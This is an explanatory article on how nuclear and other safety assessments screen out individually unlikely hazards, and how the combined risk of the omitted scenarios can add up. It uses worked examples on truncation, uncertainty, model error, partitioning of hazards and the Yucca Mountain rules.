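# Cumulative risk from many individually screened-out hazards

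## How safety assessments screen out unlikely hazards

A safety assessment of a nuclear plant, a railway or a chemical works begins with a list of scenarios, each describing one way harm could occur. The list is usually too long to study in full, so analysts remove the scenarios that look too unlikely or too harmless to matter and study the rest. Engineers call this screening. In many assessments, an analyst may screen out a scenario if its estimated frequency is below a fixed number, called the cutoff.

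Each omission may be sound by itself, but a test that looks at one scenario at a time does not limit the cumulative risk, which is the sum of the risks from all the screened-out hazards. The problem is easiest to see in nuclear engineering, where analysts quantify the risk of each scenario and add up the results. Developers of advanced AI models face a version of the same problem because they commonly assess risks by category, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and compare each result with a separate threshold.

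### From one event to a plant's total risk

Drouin, Gonzalez and colleagues wrote the *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. It defines risk as the combined answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. Analysts answer these questions with numbers using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), usually called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) outside the United States. They list accident scenarios, estimate how often each would happen, and add up the results. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe the method as essentially the modelling of systems.

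A scenario starts with an initiating event, which disrupts the plant's normal operation, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. Further failures may follow, such as a pump not starting or an operator missing a step. The plant either reaches a safe state or suffers damage to the reactor core. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year, summed over all scenarios. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is the probability of core damage given that a particular initiating event has happened. An initiating event's contribution to CDF is its frequency multiplied by its CCDP.

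Solar storms make a short example, which Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) work through in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear Power Plants*. They take the frequency of a storm stronger than the one of March 1989 as 0.0196 per year, or about once in 51 years. Such a storm could knock out the grid and leave a plant without outside power. In the newer reactor designs that they consider, the probability that core damage would follow is about 1 in a million, or less. The contribution to CDF is therefore

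0.0196 per year × 0.000001 ≈ 0.00000002 per year,

or 2 in 100 million. A fairly common event adds very little, because the plant copes with it well. An event thousands of times rarer could add more if it wrecked the plant outright.

Some frequencies are estimated for events that nobody has ever seen. Fiely and colleagues estimate the frequency of solar flares larger than any on record from four centuries of sunspot observations, which include no such flare. They use a standard statistical convention that counts zero events as half an event, so the estimate is 0.5 divided by 400 years, or 0.00125 per year. The figure therefore depends on that convention and the length of the record rather than on observed flares.

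Assessors then add the contributions from different hazards. For the AP1000, a recent Westinghouse design, Fiely and colleagues give a CDF of 4 in 10 million per year from failures and errors inside the plant, 2 in 10 million from flooding, 7 in 10 million from fire and 9 in 10 million as an allowance for earthquakes. The total is 2.2 in a million per year. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* that adding such figures is mathematically correct because the hazards are independent, but they warn that some of the figures may be far more pessimistic than others.

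Regulators and operators base decisions on these totals, so an underestimate can lead them to misjudge the risk. According to the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), American operators can use a PRA when they ask to change how they test equipment, inspect pipes or schedule maintenance. The holder of a combined licence, which covers building and running a reactor, must have a PRA and upgrade it every four years.

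### Why analysts screen

The most obvious reason to screen out unlikely hazards is the work needed to model them all. A widely used industry list names 68 external hazards that might threaten a nuclear plant, and the guidance by Drouin and colleagues covers hazards ranging from earthquakes and hurricanes to fog, frost and mussels clogging a water intake. Many of these can strike at any severity, and each component inside the plant may fail in several ways. Drouin and colleagues write that modelling all of this would create an "unmanageably complex and unwieldy model". Even meteorites alone take considerable work to model. To estimate how often one might damage a plant, Fiely and colleagues sorted meteorites into 17 size classes and used an impact simulator to find how far the destructive blast from each would reach. They estimated about 6 such strikes in 100 million years. They still consider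 this a simplified analysis, and they doubt that refining it would make anyone safer.

Screening can also make the results clearer. Analysts often give minor hazards crude, deliberately pessimistic estimates because better ones would take too much work. Drouin and colleagues point out that if many such estimates stay in the total, they can mask the real contributors to risk. Removing them makes it easier for an engineer to see, for example, which pump is most worth replacing.

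These reasons are good when the aim is to find a plant's weak points, but they carry less weight when the aim is to compare its total risk with a limit, since that comparison must also include the small items, at least as a combined estimate. The standard definitions of screening cover individual items but do not mention their combined risk. In the NRC's glossary, screening distinguishes the items to include from the items to exclude "based on defined criteria". The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition refers to eliminating less significant factors in order to concentrate on the more significant ones.

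### Three kinds of screening

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which a combination of natural hazards far exceeded what the operator and the regulator had expected, nuclear authorities reviewed how they treat rare external events. One result was *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency of practice in six countries and several international bodies. The survey sorts screening into three kinds: deterministic, by absolute frequency, and relative to the particular plant.

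Deterministic screening relies on standard practice, judgement or regulation and does not require a probability estimate. It typically removes hazards that cannot occur at the site, such as an avalanche in a desert or a tsunami far inland. An analyst may also drop a hazard that develops so slowly that the staff would have ample time to respond. Dropping storm surge loses nothing if the flooding analysis already covers it. But a judgement made without numbers can be wrong. Drouin and colleagues do not allow an analyst to drop a hazard just because the plant's design already provides for it, since a calculation might show a core damage frequency too high to ignore.

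Screening by absolute frequency lets the analyst exclude any hazard rarer than a fixed cutoff. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives the example of a meteorite more than 5 kilometres across, which it supposes hits the Earth with a probability of 5 in 100 million per year. An analyst might decide to ignore anything less frequent than that. The result depends a good deal on whether the cutoff applies to the event or to its contribution to CDF. The solar storm above is nearly 20,000 times too frequent to be screened out by a cutoff of 1 in a million per year on the event itself, but its contribution to CDF is well below that cutoff.

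The result of screening also depends on which estimate the analyst compares with the cutoff. The agency found that most of the documents it reviewed do not specify whether a cutoff refers to a mean, a median or an upper bound. These can differ widely for rare events. Even for a small leak of reactor coolant, a well-studied fault, the published range is from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 per year.

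Relative screening takes the particular plant into account. Analysts may calculate the conditional core damage probability for each initiating event and compare it with a preset threshold, as the NRC does when it sets aside minor inspection findings. They may also drop a scenario that makes up less than a set share, perhaps 1 per cent, of the plant's own risk. The safer the plant, the more this share-based cutoff differs from a fixed one. A fixed cutoff of 1 in a million per year would screen out a scenario contributing just under that amount. On the AP1000, such a scenario would more than double the risk from failures inside the plant and would be nearly half as large as the design's whole reported core damage frequency.

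When screening involves numbers, the analyst often starts with a bounding analysis, a simplified estimate designed to be at least as high as the true risk. For example, the analyst might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything in it, or that an operator who could make a mistake always does. If this estimate falls below the cutoff, the true risk should too, and a detailed study would add little. The recorded estimate for a screened-out scenario may therefore be much too high. Adding up such estimates gives an upper limit on the total risk from those scenarios, which may be well above a best estimate.

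### A worked case

Suppose that the analysts for one reactor apply a cutoff of 1 in a million per year to each scenario's contribution to CDF. They find 150 separate scenarios that each contribute 8 in 10 million. Every one of them passes, and the analysts may leave out all 150. Together the scenarios contribute

150 × 0.0000008 = 0.00012 per year,

or 1.2 in 10,000. A single scenario would damage the core about once in 1.25 million years of operation. The whole group would do so about once in 8,300.

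A guideline often used for a plant's entire CDF is 1 in 10,000 per year. Fiely and colleagues cite it as the level of total risk up to which American plants may still make voluntary changes based on a PRA, and they infer that a cutoff of 1 in a million became standard because it is only about a hundredth of that. This reasoning holds for one omitted scenario or for five, but in this example the first 125 add up to the whole guideline, without counting any scenario the analysts modeled. If the detailed part of the assessment gives a CDF of 5 in 100,000, the plant appears to be at half the guideline, but including the omitted scenarios raises its CDF to 1.7 in 10,000.

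The example uses invented, unfavourable numbers. It puts all 150 scenarios close to the cutoff and treats 8 in 10 million as the true value for each. If the typical omitted scenario were a hundred times rarer, the total would be a little over 1 in a million and nobody would need to worry. An engineer cannot tell from the cutoff alone which situation the plant is in, so some nuclear guidance, including that of Drouin and colleagues, also limits the screened total, the sum of everything the analysts screened out.

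### Screened out, never identified, or accepted

When analysts screen out a scenario, they have identified it, compared it with a criterion and recorded why they dropped it. If the criterion was numerical, an estimate exists and a later reader can add it to the others. A scenario that nobody identified has no estimate, so a rule about sums cannot cover it. Drouin and colleagues therefore treat known and unknown omissions separately. They recommend bounding analysis for known omissions, and for unknown ones they rely on precautions such as safety margins, the extra capacity that designers build into equipment.

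The risk from an accepted scenario is counted in the published total. Fire on the AP1000, for example, was fully analysed, and the plant's published core damage frequency includes the 7 in 10 million per year from fire. Whoever approves the plant accepts that risk knowingly and can weigh it against the others. If the analysts had screened fire out, a fire would be just as likely, but the reported core damage frequency would be about a third lower.

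Some omissions in real assessments fit none of these descriptions neatly. In a large PRA of a reference plant, the NRC excluded terrorism and sabotage from the scope of the study. Everyone involved knew of the danger but chose not to study it, without claiming that its frequency fell below a cutoff. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that plant assessments also typically omit war and pandemics, although history suggests that they recur every few decades or centuries. It describes such events as screened "purposefully or not", and suggests that one could argue for dropping much rarer events too, so that including them while omitting likelier ones doesn't bias the results. This would make the assessment more consistent but increase the total risk omitted.

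## How large the total of the omitted scenarios can be

If analysts screen out N scenarios, each with a frequency below a cutoff c, the cutoff guarantees only that their total frequency is less than N × c. With 150 scenarios and a cutoff of 1 in a million per year, the total could be up to 1.5 in 10,000 per year. With 15 scenarios the limit falls to 1.5 in 100,000, and with 15,000 it rises to 1.5 in 100, far above any tolerable core damage frequency. An analyst who reports the cutoff but not the number of scenarios has therefore put no limit on the total. N also depends on how finely the analysts divided the hazards. Cepin (2005), who developed a method for choosing cutoffs in nuclear assessments, concluded that larger and more complex models need stricter cutoffs than the guidance of the time recommended.

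### Adding frequencies and adding probabilities

The screened total is an average number of events per year. A decision-maker may want a slightly different quantity, the chance that at least one of the events happens. That chance can't be smaller than the largest single probability, and by Boole's inequality it can't be larger than the sum of them all. Its place between those limits depends on how much the events overlap. Take the worked case of 150 scenarios at 8 in 10 million per year each. If they always happen together, the chance of at least one in a year is also 8 in 10 million. If no two can happen in the same year, it equals the sum, 1.2 in 10,000. If they are independent, it is 1 minus the chance that none of them happens:

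1 − (1 − 0.0000008)^150 ≈ 0.000119993,

which is below the simple sum by less than 0.01 per cent.

The sum becomes a poor approximation when the probabilities are large. Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, give the example of a system of six components that fails if any three fail, where each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. There are 20 possible trios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing together, so the sum is 2 per cent. The exact answer is 1.585 per cent, because the sum counts an outcome with four or more failures once for every trio it contains. At the frequencies that analysts normally screen out, this overcounting is negligible.

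The expected number of events in a year is the sum of the expected numbers for each kind of event, even if the kinds are not independent. If two kinds always occur in the same year, their events come in pairs with longer quiet periods between, but the average number per century is the same as if they were independent. Dependence does matter when analysts estimate the frequencies, because a storm that brings both wind and flooding may disable equipment that would survive either one alone.

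The frequencies being added must also be for the same outcome, and no accident should be counted twice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) points out in *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) that models of faults inside a plant often include power cuts caused by weather. Adding a separate storm model may then count some of those power cuts again.

### How the frequencies are spread

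The screened total comes close to N × c only if most of the scenarios are just under the cutoff. Some of the best evidence on where they fall comes from PRA computer models. These models break accidents down into minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to cause the accident, such as a burst pipe followed by the loss of two pumps. A large model contains more cut sets than a computer can list, so the software discards any below a cutoff, which engineers call truncation. This is an automated form of screening, and engineers can see how much it left out by lowering the cutoff and running the model again.

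Epstein and Rauzy give a hypothetical example in which truncation discards most of the risk. An analyst keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of 1 in a billion each and discards a million with a probability of 1 in 100 billion each. The kept cut sets add up to 1 in a million and the discarded ones to 1 in 100,000, so the analysis misses about ten times as much risk as it reports. Epstein and Rauzy complain that most practitioners largely ignore the problem.

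Choi and Cho (2005), in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, found a far milder case in a model with 677 basic failures. The software found 230 cut sets at a cutoff of 1 in 100 million, and 103,170 when they lowered the cutoff by a factor of 10 million. For the nearly 103,000 cut sets that the higher cutoff had discarded, the ceiling N × c is about 1 in 1,000, four times the failure probability of the whole system. Those cut sets added only about 1 per cent to that probability, some 400 times less than the ceiling.

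A simple model shows what makes the difference. Suppose that the number of scenarios with a frequency above f is

K × f^(−a),

where K sets the overall number of scenarios and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the list grows towards the rarer ones. Each time f falls tenfold, the number of scenarios grows by a factor of 10^a, while each new scenario carries about a tenth of the frequency. With a = 0.5 there are about 3.2 times as many scenarios in each tenfold band as in the band above, and together they carry about 32 per cent as much risk. With a = 0.9 there are 7.9 times as many, carrying 79 per cent as much.

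To find the combined frequency of every scenario below some level x, multiply each frequency by the number of scenarios at that frequency and integrate from zero to x. The result is a × K × x^(1 − a) / (1 − a). Dividing its value at the cutoff c by its value at f_max, the largest frequency on the list, cancels the constants and leaves the share of the total that the cutoff removes:

omitted share = (c / f_max)^(1 − a).

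| a | Risk in each tenfold band, relative to the band above | Omitted share if c is 1/100 of f_max | Omitted share if c is 1/10,000 of f_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 63% | 40% |

A cutoff at one hundredth of the largest frequency omits a tenth of the risk when a = 0.5 and most of it when a = 0.9. In the second case, a cutoff 100 times lower still omits 40 per cent of the risk.

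When a equals 1, every tenfold band of frequency carries the same risk, so the total grows without limit as the list extends toward zero frequency. Because a real list is finite, the omitted share depends on where it ends. If the list spans six tenfold bands and the cutoff removes the lowest four, it removes two thirds of the risk. If the list continues for another six bands, the same cutoff removes five sixths. When a is above 1, the rarest scenarios contribute the most.

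This curve is only an illustration, and a plant's hazards need not follow it. In Choi and Cho's model, the number of cut sets grew roughly tenfold over the first hundredfold reduction in the cutoff (a ≈ 0.5), but only doubled over the last tenfold reduction (a ≈ 0.3). Because growth slowed at lower cutoffs, a single value of a fitted at the higher cutoffs would have overestimated the omitted risk.

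Other plants have heavier tails. Choi (2010), in *An Extrapolation Method for Estimating Truncation Errors in PSAs*, fitted a curve to the results of a Korean assessment. Each tenfold reduction in the cutoff added about 0.52 times as much risk as the previous one, which corresponds to *a* ≈ 0.71. Choi then estimated how much risk truncation had removed from 11 Korean assessments. The omitted cut sets came to 12 or 13 per cent of the reported core damage frequency in two of them, and to between 0.3 and 1.8 per cent in the other nine. The cutoff alone doesn't explain the gap, because the two assessments with the largest omissions used a cutoff of 1 in 100 billion, and so did two that omitted only 1.0 and 1.8 per cent.

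These estimates are probably too high, because Choi's method seems always to give an upper bound. Adding overlapping cut sets also overstated the total risk by 0.4 to 2.6 per cent. In seven of the 11 assessments, this overstatement was larger than the omitted risk, so the reported figure was slightly too high.

The American standard for PRAs, as Choi quotes it, lets analysts stop lowering the cutoff when the changes in core damage frequency are shrinking and the last tenfold reduction changed it by less than 5 per cent. How much risk this can leave out depends on the tail. In the power-law model with a = 0.5, a last change of 5 per cent leaves a further 2.3 per cent undiscovered. With a = 0.9 it leaves about 19 per cent, because the remaining bands shrink more slowly. The test works only for combinations of failures already in the model, so rerunning the software will not recover a hazard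 that an analyst dropped by hand before it was modelled.

### Adding uncertain estimates

So far each scenario has had one known frequency. In practice, analysts use a probability distribution to describe a range of plausible values. They may then quote its mean (the probability-weighted average), its median (the value the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below), or an upper bound such as the 95th percentile. The choice affects both how each scenario compares with the cutoff and the total for the screened-out scenarios.

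The same 150 scenarios show by how much. Suppose that the uncertainty about each frequency follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail that nuclear analysts often use, and that the 95th percentile is ten times the median. A scenario with a median of 3 in 10 million per year then has a mean of 8 in 10 million and a 95th percentile of 3 in a million. For all 150 scenarios the sums are:

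- medians: 4.5 in 100,000 per year
- means: 1.2 in 10,000 per year
- 95th percentiles: 4.5 in 10,000 per year

The expected total is the sum of the means, which is more than twice the sum of the medians because a median does not depend on how far the upper tail extends. Among 150 scenarios, a few will probably be much more frequent than their medians, and those few make up a large part of the total. In *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, Lewis (1985) objected that results were customarily stated as medians and that adding medians across accident sequences was incorrect. Lewis wrote that the error is substantial when the uncertainties are large, as they usually are for screened-out scenarios.

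Adding upper bounds can overstate the total, because it assumes that every frequency is near the top of its range at once. If the errors in the 150 estimates are unrelated, the 95th percentile of their total is roughly 1.6 in 10,000, and the sum of the separate 95th percentiles is nearly three times that. If one unknown quantity moves all 150 up or down together, the sum is the correct 95th percentile. The mean of the total is 1.2 in 10,000 in both cases. The IAEA notes more generally that means can be added whatever the shape of the distributions and however strongly the uncertainties are linked.

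Many screened-out scenarios have only a bounding estimate. According to Drouin and colleagues, such an estimate may correspond to the 95th or 98th percentile of a realistic one, but nobody can know which without making the realistic estimate. A cruder bound, described by Backstrom and Krcal in a 2026 paper on earthquake risk, sets the conditional core damage probability to 1 for strong earthquakes, so that every such earthquake counts as a core-damaging accident. They call the result potentially "overly pessimistic". If the sum of the bounds is below the limit on total risk, the omitted scenarios fit within that limit, provided the bounds are sound. A sum above the limit shows only that some of the scenarios need a closer look.

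The IAEA's rule about means requires each scenario's mean to be correct before it is added to the sum. Analysts usually calculate that mean by multiplying the mean probabilities of the failures involved, which works only if the uncertainties in those probabilities are unrelated. Consider an accident that requires two identical valves to fail, each with a mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying gives 1 in a million. But the valves are the same make, so if that make fails more often than expected, both valves are more likely to fail. With the same lognormal uncertainty as above, the true mean for the pair is about 7 in a million. An analyst using the simple product could therefore screen out a scenario whose true mean is well above the cutoff. The IAEA says that the size of this effect varies from model to model and that analysts should not assume in advance that it is small.

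The total for a whole plant may also combine a full distribution for faults inside the plant with a single pessimistic number for an external hazard. The IAEA considers it generally acceptable to add the two, as long as the analyst understands and records what the combined figure means. Its procedure combines the distributions first, then shifts the result upwards by the single numbers. The shifted curve is correct only if those numbers are means, and it shows no uncertainty about them. These limitations hardly matter when a pessimistic number is orders of magnitude smaller than the rest of the total.

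When a pessimistic estimate dominates the total, it can weaken the screening as well as mask the main contributors. For example, if analysts may drop any scenario contributing less than 1 per cent, and a crude earthquake estimate raises a plant's reported core damage frequency from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the cutoff rises from 3 in 10 million to 1 in a million. Analysts can then drop more of the other scenarios. The IAEA thinks it neither possible nor desirable to bring every part of an assessment to the same standard. It puts more weight on knowing where the parts differ than on the combined number.

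### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A distribution around an estimate covers uncertainty about the inputs. It usually doesn't cover the possibility that the analysts used the wrong model, missed a mechanism or made an arithmetic mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this possibility can matter more than the estimate. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument in a risk report is sound. The report gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

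P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. That accounts for nearly all of the total probability, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

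Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. Journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, according to one statistical model. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. These are loose comparisons for a reactor study or a physics calculation, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may differ between fields. But the rate is clearly larger than 1 in a billion, even without a precise estimate.

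Their main case is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The analysis put the chance of producing a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument took about 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. It did contain an error, because it relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and observers could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, less than 1 in a trillion per year. The case supports the claim that expert safety arguments contain undetected flaws, but correcting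 this flaw did not reveal any danger.

The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit there is very little basis for choosing its value. A reader who puts it at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000 gets a total of 2 in a billion, barely different from the original report's 1 in a billion. They have a better answer to the objection that a flaw might just as easily mean the risk is lower than stated. They point out that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the argument to their own paper and conclude that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong, the 1 in a billion should become about 1 in 10 million.

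In legal scholarship, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, the more powerful accelerator near Geneva. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety study of the machine, had spoken of disaster probabilities below 1 in 10^40. No human argument has so small a chance of being wrong, so a figure like that is the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right.

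Screening cutoffs are much less extreme than this, and for a single scenario at 1 in 10 million per year the correction may be modest. A flaw that affects every screened estimate is a more serious problem. Suppose that each of the 150 omitted scenarios has an estimated frequency of 8 in a billion per year, for a total of 1.2 in a million, and that each estimate has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes it a hundred times too low. If the flaws are independent, one or two of the estimates will probably be wrong, and the total will be around 2.4 in a million. If the same flaw would affect all of them, there is a 99 per cent chance that the total is 1.2 in a million and a 1 per cent chance that it is 1.2 in 10,000, which is above the guideline often used for a plant's entire core damage frequency.

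The expected total is about 2.4 in a million either way, so the mean alone does not show the difference. The estimates may share a flaw because they all rely on the same short weather record, the same convention for events nobody has observed, or the same assumption that backup power will survive. A stricter cutoff gives little protection, because the flaw lowers the estimates themselves. At 8 in a billion each, all 150 scenarios would still fall below the cutoff if it were a hundred times lower than 1 in a million.

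Ord and colleagues recommend independent lines of argument, and they praise the Large Hadron Collider's black-hole study for using them. The study argues that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that even if both arguments fail, the survival of dense stars rules out a rapid destruction of the Earth. For a list of screened-out hazards, the equivalent would be a second estimate from different data and a different method. A second team using the same weather record would probably repeat the first team's mistake.

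## Why the result depends on how hazards are divided

The ceiling on the screened total, N × c, depends on the number of scenarios, N, which the analyst partly chooses. An analyst could treat a site's flood risk as one scenario, or as a separate scenario for each nearby river or each extra metre of water. Each way of dividing the risk is called a partition. If the cutoff applies to each scenario separately, the same flood risk may exceed the cutoff under one partition and be screened out under another.

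### Splitting a risk until every part passes

Any risk R above the cutoff c can be divided into n equal parts, where n is a whole number larger than R / c. Each part is R / n, which is less than c, so every part is screened out even though the total risk is unchanged. For a risk of 6.5 in 100 million per year and a cutoff of 1 in 100 million, seven parts are enough.

An analyst can nearly always divide a hazard into parts small enough to screen out. Most hazards vary continuously in some physical quantity, such as wind speed or wave height, and the analyst can put the boundaries anywhere. Other hazards can be divided by date. For example, an analyst could replace "the pump fails" with twelve scenarios, one for each month, each with about a twelfth of the original frequency. A cutoff alone does not rule out such a list, although no engineer would submit one.

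Dividing scenarios more finely can raise the total risk screened out but never lower it. If a scenario is below the cutoff, its parts are too, and they add up to the same risk. If a scenario is above the cutoff, some of its parts may be below it. An analyst can therefore screen out all of a plant's risk by dividing it finely enough, even if the total is above the cutoff and would be kept as a single scenario. A careful analyst who distinguishes more ways for things to go wrong may also screen out more risk than a less careful one using the same cutoff.

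A cutoff based on a share of the plant's own risk has the same weakness. If analysts may drop anything that contributes less than 1 per cent, they can divide the entire core damage frequency into 101 equal scenarios and drop them all. A threshold on the conditional core damage probability is harder to get around by splitting. The probability for a whole event is a weighted average of the probabilities for its parts, so at least one part must have a probability as high as the whole. But an analyst can bring the average below the threshold by merging a few severe earthquakes with many harmless tremors.

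Philosophers use the same construction to argue against the idea that a small enough risk may always be ignored. In engineering, it can appear in an ordinary table of results.

### Meteorites in 17 sizes

The meteorite estimate by Fiely and colleagues is a good example, because they publish a figure for each of their 17 size classes. They divide meteorites by size because the damage varies so much. In their analysis, an object 3 to 10 metres across must land within about 1 kilometre of a plant to damage it, while one more than 1.5 kilometres across causes damage out to 1,350 kilometres. The number of objects larger than L kilometres that hit the Earth each year is roughly

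0.0000018368 × L^(−2.354).

For objects between 25 and 50 metres across, this gives 0.00873 impacts per year, or about one every 115 years. Their destructive blast reaches 24 kilometres, so an impact damages a given plant only if it lands in the roughly 1,810 square kilometres around it. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres. Multiplying the impact frequency by the ratio of the two areas gives 3.1 damaging strikes per 100 million years at that plant.

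Fiely and colleagues use a cutoff of 1 in 100 million per year for the newest reactors. Only the class from 25 to 50 metres exceeds it. The other 16 classes each fall below it but add up to about 3.5 strikes per 100 million years, so applying the cutoff to each class separately would discard more than half of the risk. All 17 classes add up to 6.59 strikes per 100 million years, although the paper gives the total as 6.15. Both totals are more than six times the cutoff.

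The one class that fails would also pass if an analyst divided it further. Boundaries at 27.5, 31.1 and 37.0 metres would split it into four classes, each with about 0.77 strikes by the same formula if the blast radius stays at 24 kilometres. The table compares four ways of dividing the same risk, in strikes per 100 million years.

| Partition | Classes above the cutoff | Screened out | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
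| One class | All meteorites | 0 | 6.59 |
| Four classes (3–25 m, 25–50 m, 50–100 m, over 100 m) | 25–50 m and over 100 m | 1.53 | 5.06 |
| The 17 published classes | 25–50 m | 3.49 | 3.10 |
| 20 classes, with 25–50 m split into four | None | 6.59 | 0 |

These figures count every strike that causes winds of 100 miles per hour at the plant as a core-damaging accident, though Fiely and colleagues think newer designs can probably withstand stronger winds. For the largest objects, however, the figure may be too low. The class above 1.5 kilometres passes the screen, at 0.79 strikes per 100 million years, only because the calculation leaves out impacts more than 1,350 kilometres away. Fiely and colleagues acknowledge that this may be optimistic, since an impact of that size would affect the whole planet. Counting every such impact would raise the figure to about 71.

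Fiely and colleagues compare the cutoff with the total for all sizes, not with each row, and conclude that the hazard needs further analysis. They treat solar storms the same way, adding the contribution from storms stronger than any on record to that from weaker ones. They divide a hazard to calculate its risk, then add up the parts before screening, which is sound practice.

Risks are added only within each hazard, so the total depends on what the analyst counts as one hazard. Fiely and colleagues discuss meteorites and falling satellites under one heading, but their total covers only meteorites. Including satellites would raise that total, while treating them as a separate hazard would give them their own cutoff.

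### Standard lists and natural groupings

A regulator could fix the partition, and therefore N, by requiring every analyst to use the same list of hazards and to apply the cutoff to each entry as a whole. With the industry's list of 68 external hazards and a cutoff of 1 in a million per year, the screened total would be below 6.8 in 100,000 per year, which is still about two thirds of the guideline often used for a plant's entire core damage frequency. A cutoff of 1 in 100 million per year would lower the ceiling to 6.8 in 10 million.

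A standard list makes different assessments comparable and prevents analysts from splitting an awkward hazard. But the people who write the list must still decide whether fog and frost are one entry or two, and whether earthquakes of every strength belong in a single entry. If a later edition splits one entry into two, the ceiling on cumulative risk rises even though no plant has changed.

Grouping by cause has a firmer physical basis. Storms of different strengths share a mechanism and a weather record, so analysts often estimate their frequencies together. But most accidents have a chain of causes, and the grouping depends on which link the analyst chooses. Fiely and colleagues note that a distant meteorite impact could disturb the power grid and leave a plant without outside power, as a solar storm could. The two hazards have different origins but begin the same kind of accident at the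 plant. Hazards can also be divided by severity. Fiely and colleagues treat a volcanic super-eruption as a separate hazard, with a frequency of about 1 in 730,000 years for Yellowstone. A super-eruption is an eruption at the top of the explosivity scale, so an analyst who grouped strictly by cause would add smaller eruptions to the same group.

Analysts could instead group scenarios by outcome. If the outcome is core damage, every scenario belongs to the same group, and the cutoff becomes a limit on the plant's total core damage frequency. The result then no longer depends on how hazards are divided, but there are no separate groups to screen out. Narrower outcomes, such as core damage with the containment building intact, make screening possible again, but someone must decide how many outcomes to distinguish. Analysts also have to follow each scenario to its end to know which group it belongs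 to, which is much of the work that screening is supposed to save.

### Yucca Mountain and the ban on narrow definitions

Another approach lets analysts choose how to divide the hazards but forbids definitions that are too narrow. American regulators did this for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy planned to bury spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste. The department applied for a licence in 2008. In 2010 the Obama administration and Congress cut off funding, which in practice stopped the project (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2013, *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*).

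The department had to estimate how much radiation might reach people living near the site over thousands of years. The rules divide whatever could affect the repository into features (such as fractures in the rock), events (such as earthquakes) and processes (such as water seeping through the ground). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), the department's assessments "shall not include consideration" of any that have less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring. Fiely and colleagues use the same cutoff, but here the exclusion is compulsory. Without some check on definitions, the department would have had to ignore any event it had defined narrowly enough to fall below the cutoff.

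The department could also leave out a more likely event if including it would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. This kind of test also depends on how hazards are divided, because each part of a risk changes the expected radiation dose less than the whole risk does.

The cutoff was much higher for two narrower assessments, one of groundwater and one of people accidentally drilling into the repository, because these also had to exclude events that were merely "unlikely". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wrote the underlying standards, suggested defining these as events with a chance below 1 in a million per year. The NRC chose 1 in 100,000 per year, which is about a 10 per cent chance over 10,000 years. It explained in the Federal Register (2002) that these assessments should focus on the repository's likely behaviour, and that even a 1 per cent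 chance was neither expected nor likely. At this cutoff, defining events narrowly could exclude something quite probable. An event with a 16 per cent chance over 10,000 years would have stayed in, but if the department had defined it as two events with a chance of about 8 per cent each, both would have been excluded.

The unit of time can also affect which hazards are excluded. Until 2008, the EPA expressed the main cutoff as 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The newer wording, 1 in 100 million per year, is equivalent for an event with a steady annual frequency. Rechard and colleagues point out that the two can differ for something without an annual frequency, such as a waste container that fails early. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 5 in 100,000. The older wording excludes it because the chance is below 1 in 10,000, while the newer wording includes it because the chance is far above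 1 in 100 million. But if the analyst spreads the chance evenly over 10,000 years, it becomes 5 in a billion per year, and the newer wording excludes it as well.

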